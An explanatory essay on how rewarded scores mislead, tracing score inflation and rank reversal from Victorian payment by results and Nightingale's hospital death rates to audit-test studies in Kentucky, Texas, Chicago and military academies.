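# When the best scores mislead: evidence from school examinations and hospital performance tables

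## What a score stands for and what changes when it carries rewards

Governments, insurers and parents often judge schools and hospitals by a score, such as a pass rate or a death rate. Few of them care about the score itself. They use a pass rate because it indicates how much pupils have learned, and a death rate because it indicates how well a hospital looks after its patients. Learning and quality of care are the original properties, meaning the things people introduced the scores to measure. Each score is a proxy, a countable quantity that stands in for the original property because the two usually change together.

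A proxy can be poor from the start, or it can start out good and become poor once it has stakes, meaning that money, jobs, licences or reputations depend on it. A teacher whose salary depends on the pass rate can raise it by teaching better or by means that don't help pupils learn more, and the two look alike from outside. Victorian Britain had an early case of each problem, one in its elementary schools and one in its hospitals.

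### Payment by results in English schools

Before 1862, part of the state's aid to elementary schools depended on attendance. According to Hansard for 13 February 1862, the grant averaged about 5 shillings (5s.) for each child who attended on at least 176 days in the year, provided the school had spent 14s. per child. Robert Lowe, the minister in charge, wanted to pay for learning as well. Latham's *Payment by Results Revisited?* attributes this to thrift and a faith in calculation. Lowe more or less promised the House of Commons that schooling would be either efficient or cheap.

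The Committee of Council on Education's *Revised Code 1862* set the new grant rates. A school could claim 4s. a year for each pupil in average attendance at its day meetings. It could claim another 8s. for each pupil over six who had attended more than 200 morning or afternoon meetings, but an inspector first examined the child in reading, writing and arithmetic. The school lost 2s. 8d. for each subject the child failed, so it received none of the 8s. if the child failed all three. A regular pupil who passed everything brought in about 12s., two-thirds of which depended on one day's examination.

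The Code set six standards of difficulty. At Standard I, a child read a story in words of one syllable and added and subtracted figures up to ten. At Standard VI, a child read a paragraph from a newspaper and worked a sum in bills of parcels. Lowe's department had foreseen some of the ways a school might cheat. No child could sit the same standard twice, so a school could not claim money for the same easy pass every year. The department withheld the whole grant if the attendance registers were unreliable, and cut it by a tenth to a half if the inspector found faults in the teaching.

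Matthew Arnold, the poet, earned his living as a school inspector and conducted all the early examinations in his district himself to see how they worked. His 1863 report is fairly balanced. Under the old system, he had picked a few children to read and then questioned the whole class, in good schools on grammar, geography and history too. Now he heard every child read, which he considered an improvement. He also thought the attention to reading had already improved the reading books, whose compilers had begun to drop sentences like "the crocodile is viviparous". But he no longer asked questions, and his forms no longer had entries for grammar, geography and history. A boy who had mastered decimals read one paragraph aloud and did a couple of easy sums. Some seven-year-olds were too frightened to speak to a stranger, and their schools lost money as a result.

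By 1869 he was much harsher. His complaint was that schools could get children through the examination without teaching them to read, write or do arithmetic, and he explained how:

- In reading, the Code asked for a paragraph from a book used in the school. So the school chose one book for each standard and the children read it over and over all year. They could read their sentence or two to the inspector fluently, and could not read any other book fluently.
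- In writing, a Standard III child took down a sentence from the passage that he had just read aloud. Some of the books for that standard held fewer than fifty pages of prose, and by the day of the examination the child had been through them many times.
- In arithmetic a child had to get two sums out of three right. Teachers drilled the rule for that type of sum and left out the principles behind it.

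About 6 per cent of the children in Arnold's district failed in reading that year, 7.7 per cent in writing and 20 per cent in arithmetic. Arnold concluded that reading was the easiest of the three to teach by rote and arithmetic the hardest. He may have been right, but arithmetic could just as well have been harder in itself. The overall failure rate rose from 13 per cent in 1866–7 to 14.6 and then fell to 11.3, but better teaching could have caused that fall just as well as better drilling.

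Arnold thought of a test that could tell the two apart. He imagined an inspector taking a different book out of his pocket and refusing the grant for every child who could not read from it. He expected the managers to appeal to the wording of the Code, and he doubted that the department would back the inspector. Researchers now use the same idea in what they call an audit test, a second test of the same subject, with no stakes attached, that checks gains on the first.

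The department tried to remedy this by paying for more subjects. From 1867 schools could earn small extra grants for grammar, geography and history. Arnold soon met children who could recite the length and breadth of England but had never heard of Paris. He also met a class that knew the period from Caesar's landing to King Egbert in detail, but only one child in it had heard of the battle of Waterloo.

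This testimony comes from one inspector in one district, and by 1869 he openly opposed the scheme. Some of his colleagues reported that school managers were beginning to accept it. Rapple, in *An Example of Assessment in Elementary Education from Nineteenth Century Britain*, sides with Arnold and judges the system, which lasted until 1897, narrow and restrictive. Other historians are less sure. Educational differences between counties shrank over those decades, as one would hope from a scheme aimed at the weakest pupils, but nobody has the earlier figures that would show whether they were already shrinking. Arnold described pupils passing without learning, but that does not mean the schools with the most passes were the worst.

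### Farr, Nightingale and the hospital death rate

Hospital scores caused trouble before anyone had attached much money to them. William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office, which registered births and deaths, compiled figures on 106 English hospitals for 1861. Florence Nightingale, the nurse and reformer, used them to argue that bad sites, bad ventilation and overcrowding were killing patients. Her *Notes on Hospitals* (1863) gave a mortality of 90.84 per cent for the 24 London hospitals, 83.16 per cent for 12 hospitals in large towns and 39.41 per cent for 25 hospitals in the counties.

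Nightingale calculated death rates by dividing each hospital's deaths over the whole year by the number of inmates the office had counted there on a single day, 8 April 1861. For London, she divided 3,828 deaths by 4,214 inmates, which gave a rate of about 91 percent. This greatly overstated the share of patients who died, because a bed holds many patients in a year. Doctors objected that the denominator, the set of people over whom a rate is calculated, should be everyone treated. Counted that way, London hospitals of the period lost somewhere between 2.5 and 16 patients in a hundred.

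The choice of denominator can change how hospitals rank as well as the size of their death rates. Suppose a hospital has 100 beds, always full, and patients stay 36.5 days on average. It treats 1,000 people a year, and if 90 of them die, the death rate is 9 per cent of patients treated but 90 per cent of inmates, the 100 people in the hospital at any one time. A second hospital of the same size also loses 9 per cent of its patients but keeps them twice as long. It treats 500 people, 45 die, and its rate on inmates is 45 per cent. The second hospital looks twice as safe on this measure because its patients stay longer, which conflicts with Nightingale's view that a good hospital restores the sick to health quickly.

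Farr's way of counting had a legitimate use. He was the first to distinguish deaths per case from deaths per year of sickness, and epidemiologists still use both measures, now called the case-fatality rate and the hazard rate. Readers are misled when they mistake one for the other, as Nightingale herself did when, a page or so after her table, she described some of its percentages as mortality "upon the cases treated".

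She described the other weaknesses carefully, although she also called the comparison between groups of hospitals "quite reliable". Hospitals admitted patients who differed in age, disease and condition. Some took in mild ailments and others mostly dangerous ones, and she wrote that comparing those hospitals by mortality alone would be "most fallacious". Some hospitals also discharged hopeless cases, who died soon afterwards somewhere else. She had known patients to move to a second hospital and die there within a day or two, which lowered the first hospital's death rate and raised the second's.

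Suppose that two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients and lose 90. If the first sends 20 dying patients to the second, its death rate falls to 7 per cent and the second's rises to 10.8 per cent, without any change in care. Refusing to admit those patients would help the first hospital in much the same way and would be harder to detect, since a refused patient never appears in the hospital's records. Nightingale did not claim that hospitals discharged the dying to improve their figures, but hospitals have a reason to do so once a death rate brings rewards or penalties.

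She proposed looking together at recoveries, deaths, length of stay, patients' ages and diseases, and, above all, the complications that followed surgery.

### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

A century later, several writers turned observations like Arnold's into general statements. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what he called pessimistic laws. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He was claiming that both the number and the work it describes get worse.

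One of Campbell's examples isolates the effect of stakes rather well. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, although elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. He made the same point about achievement tests, which he thought could be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching but lose that value when they become the goal of the teaching. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

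In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, wrote of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). For example, if a government tries to steer the economy by restraining one measure of money, banks can invent new kinds of asset that the measure doesn't count, and the old link between that measure and the economy breaks down.

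The version most people know is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Campbell or Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article on audit in British universities, which drew on an essay Hoskin had published the year before. It doesn't specify how bad the measure becomes, which someone choosing a school needs to know.

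### Inflated, tied or reversed

In an invented example, three schools, Ash, Birch and Cedar, score 70, 60 and 50 out of 100 on an audit test of their pupils' knowledge. They had the same scores on the official examination before it carried any rewards. Then the government attaches money to the examination. For simplicity, we assume that what the pupils know stays the same.

| School | What pupils know | Inflated, order holds | Tied at the top | Order reversed |
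|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 70 | 82 | 95 | 74 |
| Birch | 60 | 73 | 95 | 81 |
| Cedar | 50 | 61 | 70 | 90 |

If all three schools spend about the same time on old papers, their scores all rise by 11 to 13 points. This is score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in the original property. A minister would be wrong to announce that pupils' learning has risen by 12 points, but a parent who picks Ash because it came top has still picked the best school.

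Ash and Birch might instead both drill every type of question until their pupils get nearly full marks. Their scores would still separate them from Cedar, but nobody could use the scores any longer to choose between the two. Arnold's examination had this defect even without drilling, since the boy who knew decimals and the boy who barely passed the same standard both earned 8s.

In the last column, Cedar has spent most of the year preparing for the test because it fears closure, while Ash has barely prepared. This is rank reversal, in which higher scorers have less of the property the score originally stood for than lower scorers do. A parent who trusts the ranking here picks the worst of the three schools.

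When scores rise faster than learning, that inflation does not support the conclusion that the ranking is worthless or that the top schools are frauds, though people often make such inferences. To show a reversal, one has to compare the schools with each other on the original property and find that the high scorers do worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar distinction for cases where people keep trying to raise a score. They call Goodhart's law weak when the extra effort does nothing for the true goal and strong when it does harm. Which of the two holds depends on how often the score and the goal differ by a very large amount.

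### Three tools for comparing scores, and the order of the checks

Different tests use different scales, so researchers usually express gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. On a test with an SD of 10 points, a gain of 5 points is 0.5 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, that gain would lift an average pupil above roughly 69 per cent of the original group.

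Value added estimates how much a teacher or school raised pupils' scores beyond what would be expected, usually given their earlier results. Risk adjustment similarly corrects a hospital's results for how ill its patients were. It answers Nightingale's worry about comparing hospitals whose patients differ, to the extent that the records of their illness are honest and complete. Risk adjustment matters most for report cards, the published tables of results for named hospitals, surgeons or schools.

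Someone with a ranking to judge can work through the checks in this order:

1. Compare the score with an audit test.
2. Check whether those at the top of the ranking do worse on the original property than those below them.
3. Find the pupils missing from the average.
4. Find the patients whom hospitals refused to treat.
5. Look at what happens near cut-offs and deadlines, where a small change in the score brings a large reward.
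6. Check how the results were recorded, and by whom.
7. Work out whether the conditions for a reversal hold.

The audit test comes first because it can detect inflation even when the cause is unknown. Checks 3 to 6 are for finding the cause, and they are often the only ones available when there is no second test. The same checks apply to AI systems' scores, with some changes in method.

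## Compare the score with a test that carried no reward

An audit test works like the unfamiliar book that Arnold imagined in an inspector's pocket. Pupils who have mostly learned how to take one particular test should lose much of their gain when they sit a different one.

### How to make the comparison

1. Find an audit test that pupils of the same age sat over the same years. Ideally outsiders give it, so that teachers never see the questions.
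2. Work out the rise in the average score on each test, and divide it by that test's SD.
3. Subtract the audit gain from the gain on the rewarded test.
4. Decide how much of the difference is inflation, and how much comes from what the two tests cover or from how hard the pupils tried.

The second step matters because newspapers and ministries usually report pass rates, which depend on where the pass mark lies. If scores follow a bell curve and half the pupils pass, a gain of 0.2 SD raises the pass rate by 8 percentage points. If 90 per cent already pass, the same gain raises it by only 3. Pass rates on two tests can therefore rise by different amounts even when pupils have improved equally on both.

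The fourth step takes judgement. Suppose scores rise by 0.40 SD on the rewarded test and by 0.10 on the audit test, leaving a gap of 0.30 to explain. Now suppose that half of the audit test covers topics outside the state's syllabus, on which pupils made no progress. The 0.10 then reflects a gain of roughly 0.20 on the topics that both tests cover, and the gap shrinks to 0.20. If pupils also take the unrewarded test less seriously than they used to, and this lowers their scores on it by 0.05, they would otherwise have gained 0.15. That implies a gain of about 0.30 on the shared topics, which reduces the estimate of inflation to 0.10.

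So the same two scores can support an estimate anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30. Whether to make the allowance for content depends on the question being asked. The allowance is fair to a teacher whose job was to teach the syllabus, but a parent who cares about mathematics in general should probably not make it, since the pupils got no better at half of what the audit test covers. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, point out that even meaningful gains carry over incompletely to another test, and they consider the simple comparison useful only when the gap is very large.

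In the United States, the usual audit test for a state's own examination is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils. A typical sample for one subject and grade in one state is about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, and no pupil or school receives a score, so head teachers have nothing to gain by drilling pupils for it, but parents can't use it to judge a particular school either. The results are also somewhat noisy. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) puts the typical error in the NAEP's figure for one state's change over two years at about 0.045 SD. A gap of 0.30 SD is far too large to be explained by that error, but a gap of 0.05 SD in a single state could easily be chance.

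### A district that went back to its old test

A gap between scores on two tests is open to dispute, because the tests may never have measured quite the same thing. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) reduced this problem in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. They studied a large, poor, urban school district that published each school's median score. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until the spring of 1986 and another from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

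The district reported its scores in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national average for children in the seventh month of third grade, which is about when the district tested its third graders.

| Score of the median school | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

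The median school's published mathematics score fell from 4.25 to 3.7 when the new test arrived, partly because the test's publisher had set the scores against a more recent and stronger national sample. By 1990 the score had risen to 4.3. But on the old test, the third-graders of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. Schools had apparently stopped preparing students for the old test and started preparing them for the new one. When both tests were scored against comparable national samples, the 1990 results were about six months lower on the old test than on the new one.

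They also compared the same children on both tests. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on the new test and at the 51st on the old one. In vocabulary, the median pupil was at the 48th percentile on the new test and at the 35th on the old one.

The reading results are less clear. The median pupil dropped only from the 42nd percentile to the 38th, and the median school did about equally well on the two tests. Reading scores on the new test had never recovered from their first fall, so they may have contained little inflation by 1990. But the four-month decline on the old test suggests that the 1986 reading scores had been inflated.

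Changes in the district's population were too small to account for the overall decline in scores on the old test. The typical school's minority enrolment had changed by less than 2 percentage points.

The gap also varied widely between schools. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new, and one scored three years and three months lower. The highest school median was 8.4 on the new test and 5.1 on the old. Some of this difference comes from the new test's scale, which stretches out the highest scores. Even so, a parent who compared schools by their published medians could have badly misjudged how far ahead the leaders were.

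### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky attached heavier stakes to its tests in the 1990s. Education Week (1998) reported that teachers' bonuses could total millions of dollars statewide if scores improved, and that schools could face sanctions such as outside intervention if they did not. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how much of the improvement was learning. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation (SD) in two years, enough to lift an average pupil above 77 per cent of the original group. Kentucky's fourth-graders had not improved on the NAEP over the same two years. In mathematics, the state scores rose over four years by about 0.6 SD in fourth grade and 0.5 in eighth, roughly four times the gains on the NAEP.

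Differences in content are a weak explanation here, because Kentucky had modelled its test partly on the NAEP. Teachers' survey answers also point to inflation. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

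Texas caused a bigger argument. Its pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the scores affected the appraisal of teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. They rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, checked the rise against the NAEP:

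- In fourth-grade reading, between 1994 and 1998, white pupils gained 0.13 SD on the NAEP and pupils of colour 0.15, which was much like the national trend. On the TAAS, the gains ran from 0.31 for white pupils to 0.49 for the group that improved most. That leaves between 0.18 and 0.34 SD to explain.
- In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas did well on both. Its NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 SD were substantially larger than the country's. The TAAS gains were larger again, although the schedules of the two tests forced the researchers to compare 1992–96 with 1994–98.
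- In eighth-grade mathematics, the NAEP gains were only slightly above the national ones, while the TAAS scores rose hugely.

The gap between black and white pupils shrank substantially on the TAAS but grew slightly on the NAEP, where by 1998 it was about twice as wide as on the TAAS. The trends may differ partly because the TAAS was too easy for the strongest pupils, who had no room to improve while the others caught up.

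A review in Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objected that scores should rise faster on a test that follows the state's curriculum than on a general one. That is true, and it is why the comparison makes an allowance for content. But I don't think it explains much of the gap in Texas's reading scores, because it is hard to see what a nine-year-old could learn about reading that counts in Texas and hardly anywhere else.

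The review also pointed out that another RAND team, led by David Grissmer, had praised Texas shortly before, based on its NAEP results. Grissmer's team used seven NAEP tests from 1990 to 1996 and adjusted for family background, while Klein's team used a different set of tests and did not adjust for it. But the two conclusions are compatible. Texas may have done better than states with similar pupils, and the TAAS may still have exaggerated how much its pupils improved.

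Klein's team also did a smaller study that bears more directly on rankings. About 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took the TAAS in the spring of 1997 and three other tests a few weeks later. For individual pupils, the correlation between TAAS mathematics and a second mathematics test was 0.46, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. For school averages, the correlation was 0.02, so a school's TAAS average was almost no help in predicting its average on the other test.

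Education Next dismissed this because 20 schools from one part of Texas are too few and were not representative. With so few schools, a true correlation as high as 0.45 could show up as 0.02 by chance. But the three unrewarded tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with each other across the same 20 schools, so the sample was large enough to reveal strong agreement. Klein and colleagues were themselves reluctant to generalize to the rest of Texas, where the usual link between pupils' poverty and low TAAS scores did appear.

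### Where the extra points come from

Chicago's records are detailed enough to suggest what teachers and pupils were doing differently. From 1996 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and staff could lose their jobs if the school did not improve. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up a grade. In 1997, nearly half of the third-graders subject to the rule fell short and had to attend summer school.

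Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, followed individual pupils before and after the change. Scores on the rewarded test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, rose sharply compared with Chicago's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities, and they rose most in the weakest schools. Scores on the state's own test, which carried low stakes, showed no comparable jump. In the final version, published in 2005, Jacob limited that last finding to the younger pupils.

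Teachers can raise a score without a matching rise in the subject as a whole in several ways, and each leaves a different trace.

Schools can move time between subjects. Chicago's scores in science and social studies, where the stakes were low, grew significantly more slowly than those in reading and mathematics. Koretz and Barron found that Kentucky's elementary teachers changed how much time they gave to mathematics and science from grade to grade, depending on which subject the state tested in that grade. An audit test of mathematics will not reveal this shift, because the extra hours may well improve students' mathematics, so science has to be tested too. Arnold noticed the same narrowing when geography no longer appeared on his forms.

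Teachers can also shift time towards topics that recur in the test. Jacob analysed the Iowa mathematics test question by question and found the largest improvements in computation and number concepts, which the test emphasised. Pupils improved little, if at all, on estimation, interpreting data and problems with several steps. The gains in the emphasised topics may be real, but treating them as a gain in mathematics as a whole overstates what pupils learned.

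Teachers can also coach pupils on the form of the question. Texas released its questions after every round, and the next year's looked much like them. If a test always gives the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle and asks for the longest, pupils can memorise that calculation and not know what to do when a different test gives the longest side and asks for one of the others. To check whether scores depended on the form of the questions, Koretz and colleagues wrote an alternative test for the district in their 1991 study. It covered the same content, but some of its questions were open-ended. They tried it out in two other districts to allow for its greater difficulty. Pupils scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than they did on the district's test.

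Scores may also rise because pupils try harder. Chicago's reading scores improved about equally in every skill, but the biggest improvements came on the questions at the end of the paper, after Jacob had adjusted for their difficulty. This suggests that more children kept working to the end. Such gains can occur without drilling, but they still count as inflation under the definition used here because the children read no better than before.

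Because the causes produce different patterns of improvement, Koretz and Hamilton recommend checking which parts of a test have improved, not just comparing totals. Researchers can also audit scores within the rewarded test. In 2011, Koretz and colleagues did this by placing audit items in New York State's mathematics tests. These items cover the same material as the regular questions but avoid their familiar form. A school whose pupils do well on the regular questions but badly on the audit items has probably been coaching.

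This has two advantages over the NAEP. It can give a result for each school, and if pupils can't tell which questions are the audit items, they should try equally hard on both kinds. But new questions may be harder for everybody, so a gap between scores on the two kinds means little until it is compared with the gap in schools under less pressure.

### Were the schools cheating, or the pupils not trying?

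Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, blames inflated scores on poor test security rather than on stakes. In 1987 John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, found that every state was reporting elementary test scores above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Schools bought these tests and gave them without supervision. Staff could look at the questions beforehand, allow extra time, use the same version year after year and even mark the tests themselves. Phelps stresses in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* that all but one of the tests Cannell analysed carried no direct legal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. He argues that scores therefore became inflated without formal stakes.

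Phelps also doubts that coaching can do much. In Becker's 1990 review of 21 published comparisons of coached and uncoached candidates for the SAT, the American college entrance test, coaching raised scores by only 0.09 SD on the verbal part and 0.16 SD on the mathematical part. Phelps also complains, reasonably, that the district and tests in the 1991 study are unidentified. If he is right, the remedy is to keep the question papers secure and leave the stakes in place.

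Cannell's evidence shows that officials will inflate scores for good publicity, which counts as a stake in the broad sense used here, though not in Phelps's narrower one. But Phelps's own figures give little support to his claim that lax security explains the inflation and stakes don't. He measured how far each state's scores stood above the national midpoint and used the NAEP to adjust for states whose pupils really were stronger. The excess was 11.4 points in states with high-stakes tests and 8.2 in the others. It was 10.6 points where security was lax and 8.9 where it was tight. So stakes made the larger difference, even though eight of the ten states with tight security had high-stakes tests. With only about two dozen states, I wouldn't rely much on either comparison, and Phelps concedes that the difference for stakes is not statistically significant.

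The coaching figures come from short commercial courses, but a school can rearrange a whole year's lessons. Still, the figures are a useful warning against assuming that a few practice papers produced a gain as large as Kentucky's.

Phelps and others have a second objection, which threatens the whole method. Pupils who know that a test doesn't count may guess, skip questions or give up early. Their scores then depend on effort as well as knowledge, and effort can vary between schools and from year to year. If pupils try less hard as they sit more tests, their audit scores will lag behind their real progress, and researchers will mistake learning for score inflation.

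Klein and colleagues answer that low effort lowers scores in every year, so its effect should mostly cancel out when gains are calculated. If indifference lowers pupils' scores by 0.2 SD in both 1994 and 1998, the gain between those years is unaffected. This holds only if effort stays steady, which they assumed but did not measure.

The 1991 study by Koretz and colleagues included a check that answers Phelps better. A few weeks after the district's own testing, they gave some pupils a parallel form of the new test, with different questions and no stakes. Scores should have fallen if the pupils had stopped trying, or if teachers had leaked the questions, allowed extra time or corrected the answers in the official round. But scores on the two forms differed by no more than one academic month or two percentile points. This is strong evidence against both of Phelps's explanations, at least in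 that district. It isn't conclusive, because only about 135 pupils took part, they were stronger than the rest of the sample, and they may have benefited from practice in the earlier sitting.

In Chicago, Jacob and Steven Levitt found that cheating increased substantially once the tests carried high stakes, but they estimated that the increase accounted for an extremely small part of the gains. Cheating could matter far more elsewhere, as it did in Atlanta. In Texas, teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils, and Klein and colleagues did not try to measure cheating.

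### When scores without stakes rise too

Kentucky and Texas are famous because their gaps were so large. reardon and colleagues compared changes in state test and NAEP scores nationally from 2009 to 2024, leaving out the pandemic interval of 2019–22. On average, state scores rose about 0.05 SD more than NAEP scores in each two-year period. Earlier estimates, for 26 states in 2003–05 and four states in the 1990s, put the difference at about 0.08 SD. At 0.05 SD every two years, the gap would reach 0.25 SD in ten years, although few states keep the same test for that long. In the latest period, 2022–24, state scores rose by 0.05 SD while NAEP scores stayed flat.

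reardon and colleagues do not claim that all of this is inflation, since state tests may also cover what schools teach more closely. They also found that states with larger gains on their own tests tended to have larger gains on the NAEP. Since 2015, the correlation has been about 0.6, after allowing for sampling error. State scores therefore overstate progress on average while still giving some idea of which states have improved more.

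Stakes can also produce learning that shows up on an unrewarded test. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, required every state to test pupils in grades three to eight each year and to act against schools that repeatedly fell short. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, used states that already had similar penalties as a comparison group, because the law changed less for them. It examined whether NAEP scores in the other states rose further above their earlier trend than in the comparison states.

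Dee and Jacob estimated that pressure on schools had raised NAEP scores in fourth-grade mathematics by 0.23 SD by 2007. Eighth-grade mathematics scores also improved, particularly among groups of pupils who had usually done badly. Coaching for a state's own test can't easily account for gains on the NAEP. NAEP scores can rise for other reasons, such as a change in which pupils sit the test, and people have raised this doubt about Mississippi's more recent gains. But Dee and Jacob's result is good evidence that pressure on schools led some children to learn more mathematics.

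The states' own scores may still have been inflated. The excess of 0.08 SD on state tests in 2003–05 falls within the same years, so real learning and inflation probably happened together. In fourth-grade reading, Dee and Jacob found no evidence that the law had raised NAEP scores.

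## Check whether the top of the ranking is reversed

The NAEP can show that a state's scores rose too much, but a parent choosing between two schools needs to know whether the higher scorer is still the better school. Checking this requires a second measure of the same schools, teachers or hospitals, preferably one they can't easily influence. For teachers, it might be their pupils' results in later courses or adult earnings. For hospitals, it might be deaths, which are hard to overlook.

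A correlation close to 0 between the two measures makes the ranking useless, but a correlation clearly below 0 means the ranking is reversed, and the parent would do better to choose from the bottom.

Measuring the later outcome as a change from the first score can easily create a false reversal. Suppose two classes know the same amount, but one scores 60 on a test and the other scores 65 by luck. A year later both score 70. The lucky class has gained 5 points and the other 10, so the class that came top seems to have learned less. Comparing the later scores themselves avoids this mistake.

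### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

This check is hard to carry out on teachers at most universities, because keen students choose professors they have heard are good, professors set and mark their own examinations, and students who did badly drop the subject. The United States Air Force Academy avoids these problems. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses the records of 10,534 students who attended the academy between 2000 and 2007.

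The academy's registrar decides which teacher each student gets. He spreads the women evenly over the classes, then the men recruited as athletes, then everyone else, and allocates students at random within each group. Carrell and West checked that the allocation was random by comparing the ability of each class with that of 10,000 classes drawn at random from the same course. They ran 80 tests by each of two methods. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about four in 80 should fail by chance alone. One failed by the first method and three by the second.

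All the professors of a course follow the same syllabus, and their students sit the same examination at the same time. The mathematics professors mark it together, with each professor marking the same question for every student in the course, so a generous marker helps everybody equally. In introductory calculus, professors could not award marks for quizzes or class participation. Afterwards every student, including those who go on to study the humanities, has to take more courses that depend on calculus, among them a second calculus course and several in engineering. The registrar allocates the professors for those courses at random too.

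Carrell and West estimated how much value each professor of introductory calculus added to students' marks in that course and to the same students' marks in the later courses. They call the second effect "deep learning". Both effects were small. A professor one SD better than average raised marks by about 0.05 SD, whether in calculus or later. In calculus, that was about 0.6 per cent of the final mark, enough to lift an average student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

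Professors who ranked higher on current marks tended to rank lower on later marks, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings. Professors with more than three years' experience did worse than newer colleagues on current marks but better on later ones. The professor who came last on later marks was seventh best on current marks and sixth best in the students' evaluations.

That last case could easily be a coincidence. The study had details of 91 calculus professors. If the two rankings were unrelated, the professor who came last in one would still be in the top seven of the other about one time in 13.

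The correlation of −0.68 also looks stronger than it is. Carrell and West directly estimated the covariance between the two effects as −0.0004, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.0051 to 0.0043. Given how much professors differed on each measure, −0.0004 corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.15, and the interval allows any correlation from −1 to 1. Another statistical method also gave a negative but non-significant result.

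The ranks probably disagree so strongly because of how Carrell and West estimated each professor's effect. A class may do well because of its professor or because of something peculiar to that group of students, and their method has to separate the two. The peculiarities of a class turned out to affect its later marks almost exactly as much as its calculus marks. So when a professor's classes did well in both, the method attributed most of that success to the classes. When they did well in calculus and badly later, the peculiarities of the classes couldn't explain the difference, so the method attributed more of the results to the professor.

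This makes the negative correlation between professors' two scores look stronger than it is. By a rough calculation from the published figures, an underlying correlation of −0.15 would appear as about −0.5 or −0.6 between the estimates for a professor with seven classes of 20 students. The results for experience come from the same estimates, so they need the same caution. The study had an excellent design for testing whether the best-scoring teachers are the worst, but it had too few professors, and they differed too little, to give a precise answer. It is nevertheless often cited as proof that the best-scoring teachers are the worst.

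If the reversal is real, it could have several causes. Professors saw the examination paper in advance and had to choose how much time to spend on its contents. Carrell and West suggest that new professors may have kept closely to the tested material while experienced ones taught more broadly. The seventh check gives the conditions under which such a trade-off can reverse a ranking. Students who found calculus easy may also have picked up bad study habits. Or those with a weak calculus professor may have worked harder afterwards to make up for a poor grade, in which case their later marks are weak evidence of how well the professor taught.

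### Who marked the work?

A similar natural experiment took place at Bocconi University in Milan, which randomly assigned students who entered in 1998 to classes, with a new draw for each compulsory course. *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) compared teachers' effectiveness with students' ratings of them. A 2011 draft estimated the effects of 230 classes on students' grades in their other compulsory courses, most of which came later.

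The best and worst teachers of a course differed by 0.23 SD in their effect on those grades. An earlier draft by Braga and colleagues put the gap at 0.43 SD, so its size depends a good deal on the method. Teachers whose students got high grades in their own examination tended to have students who did worse elsewhere. This negative relationship was statistically significant at Bocconi.

The Bocconi study may not confirm the Air Force Academy result, because Bocconi marked its examinations differently. All the classes in a degree programme answered the same questions, but each teacher marked their own class's papers. A coordinator checked for large discrepancies between teachers but could have missed small ones. A teacher could therefore rank high on grades by coaching students for the examination or by marking generously.

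Generous marking raises grades without affecting what students know, so on its own it would make grades a poor guide to teaching. It would reverse the ranking only if it also caused students to learn less.

It seems to do that at the United States Naval Academy. Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021), in *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, used the Academy's records from 1997 to 2017. In calculus, chemistry and physics, a coordinator writes the final examination and a committee marks it. The examination typically counts for 30 per cent of the grade, and the instructor has some control over the rest. Insler and colleagues could therefore estimate separately how much each instructor raised examination scores and overall grades.

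Instructors who raised scores on the common examination also raised their students' grades in the next course, so the ranking by examination scores was not reversed. But among instructors whose students did equally well on the examination, the students of more lenient instructors did worse in the next course. In calculus, students who had two lenient instructors in a row scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in the third course than students who had two instructors of middling leniency. Having two strict instructors in a row raised grades in the third course by slightly more than that.

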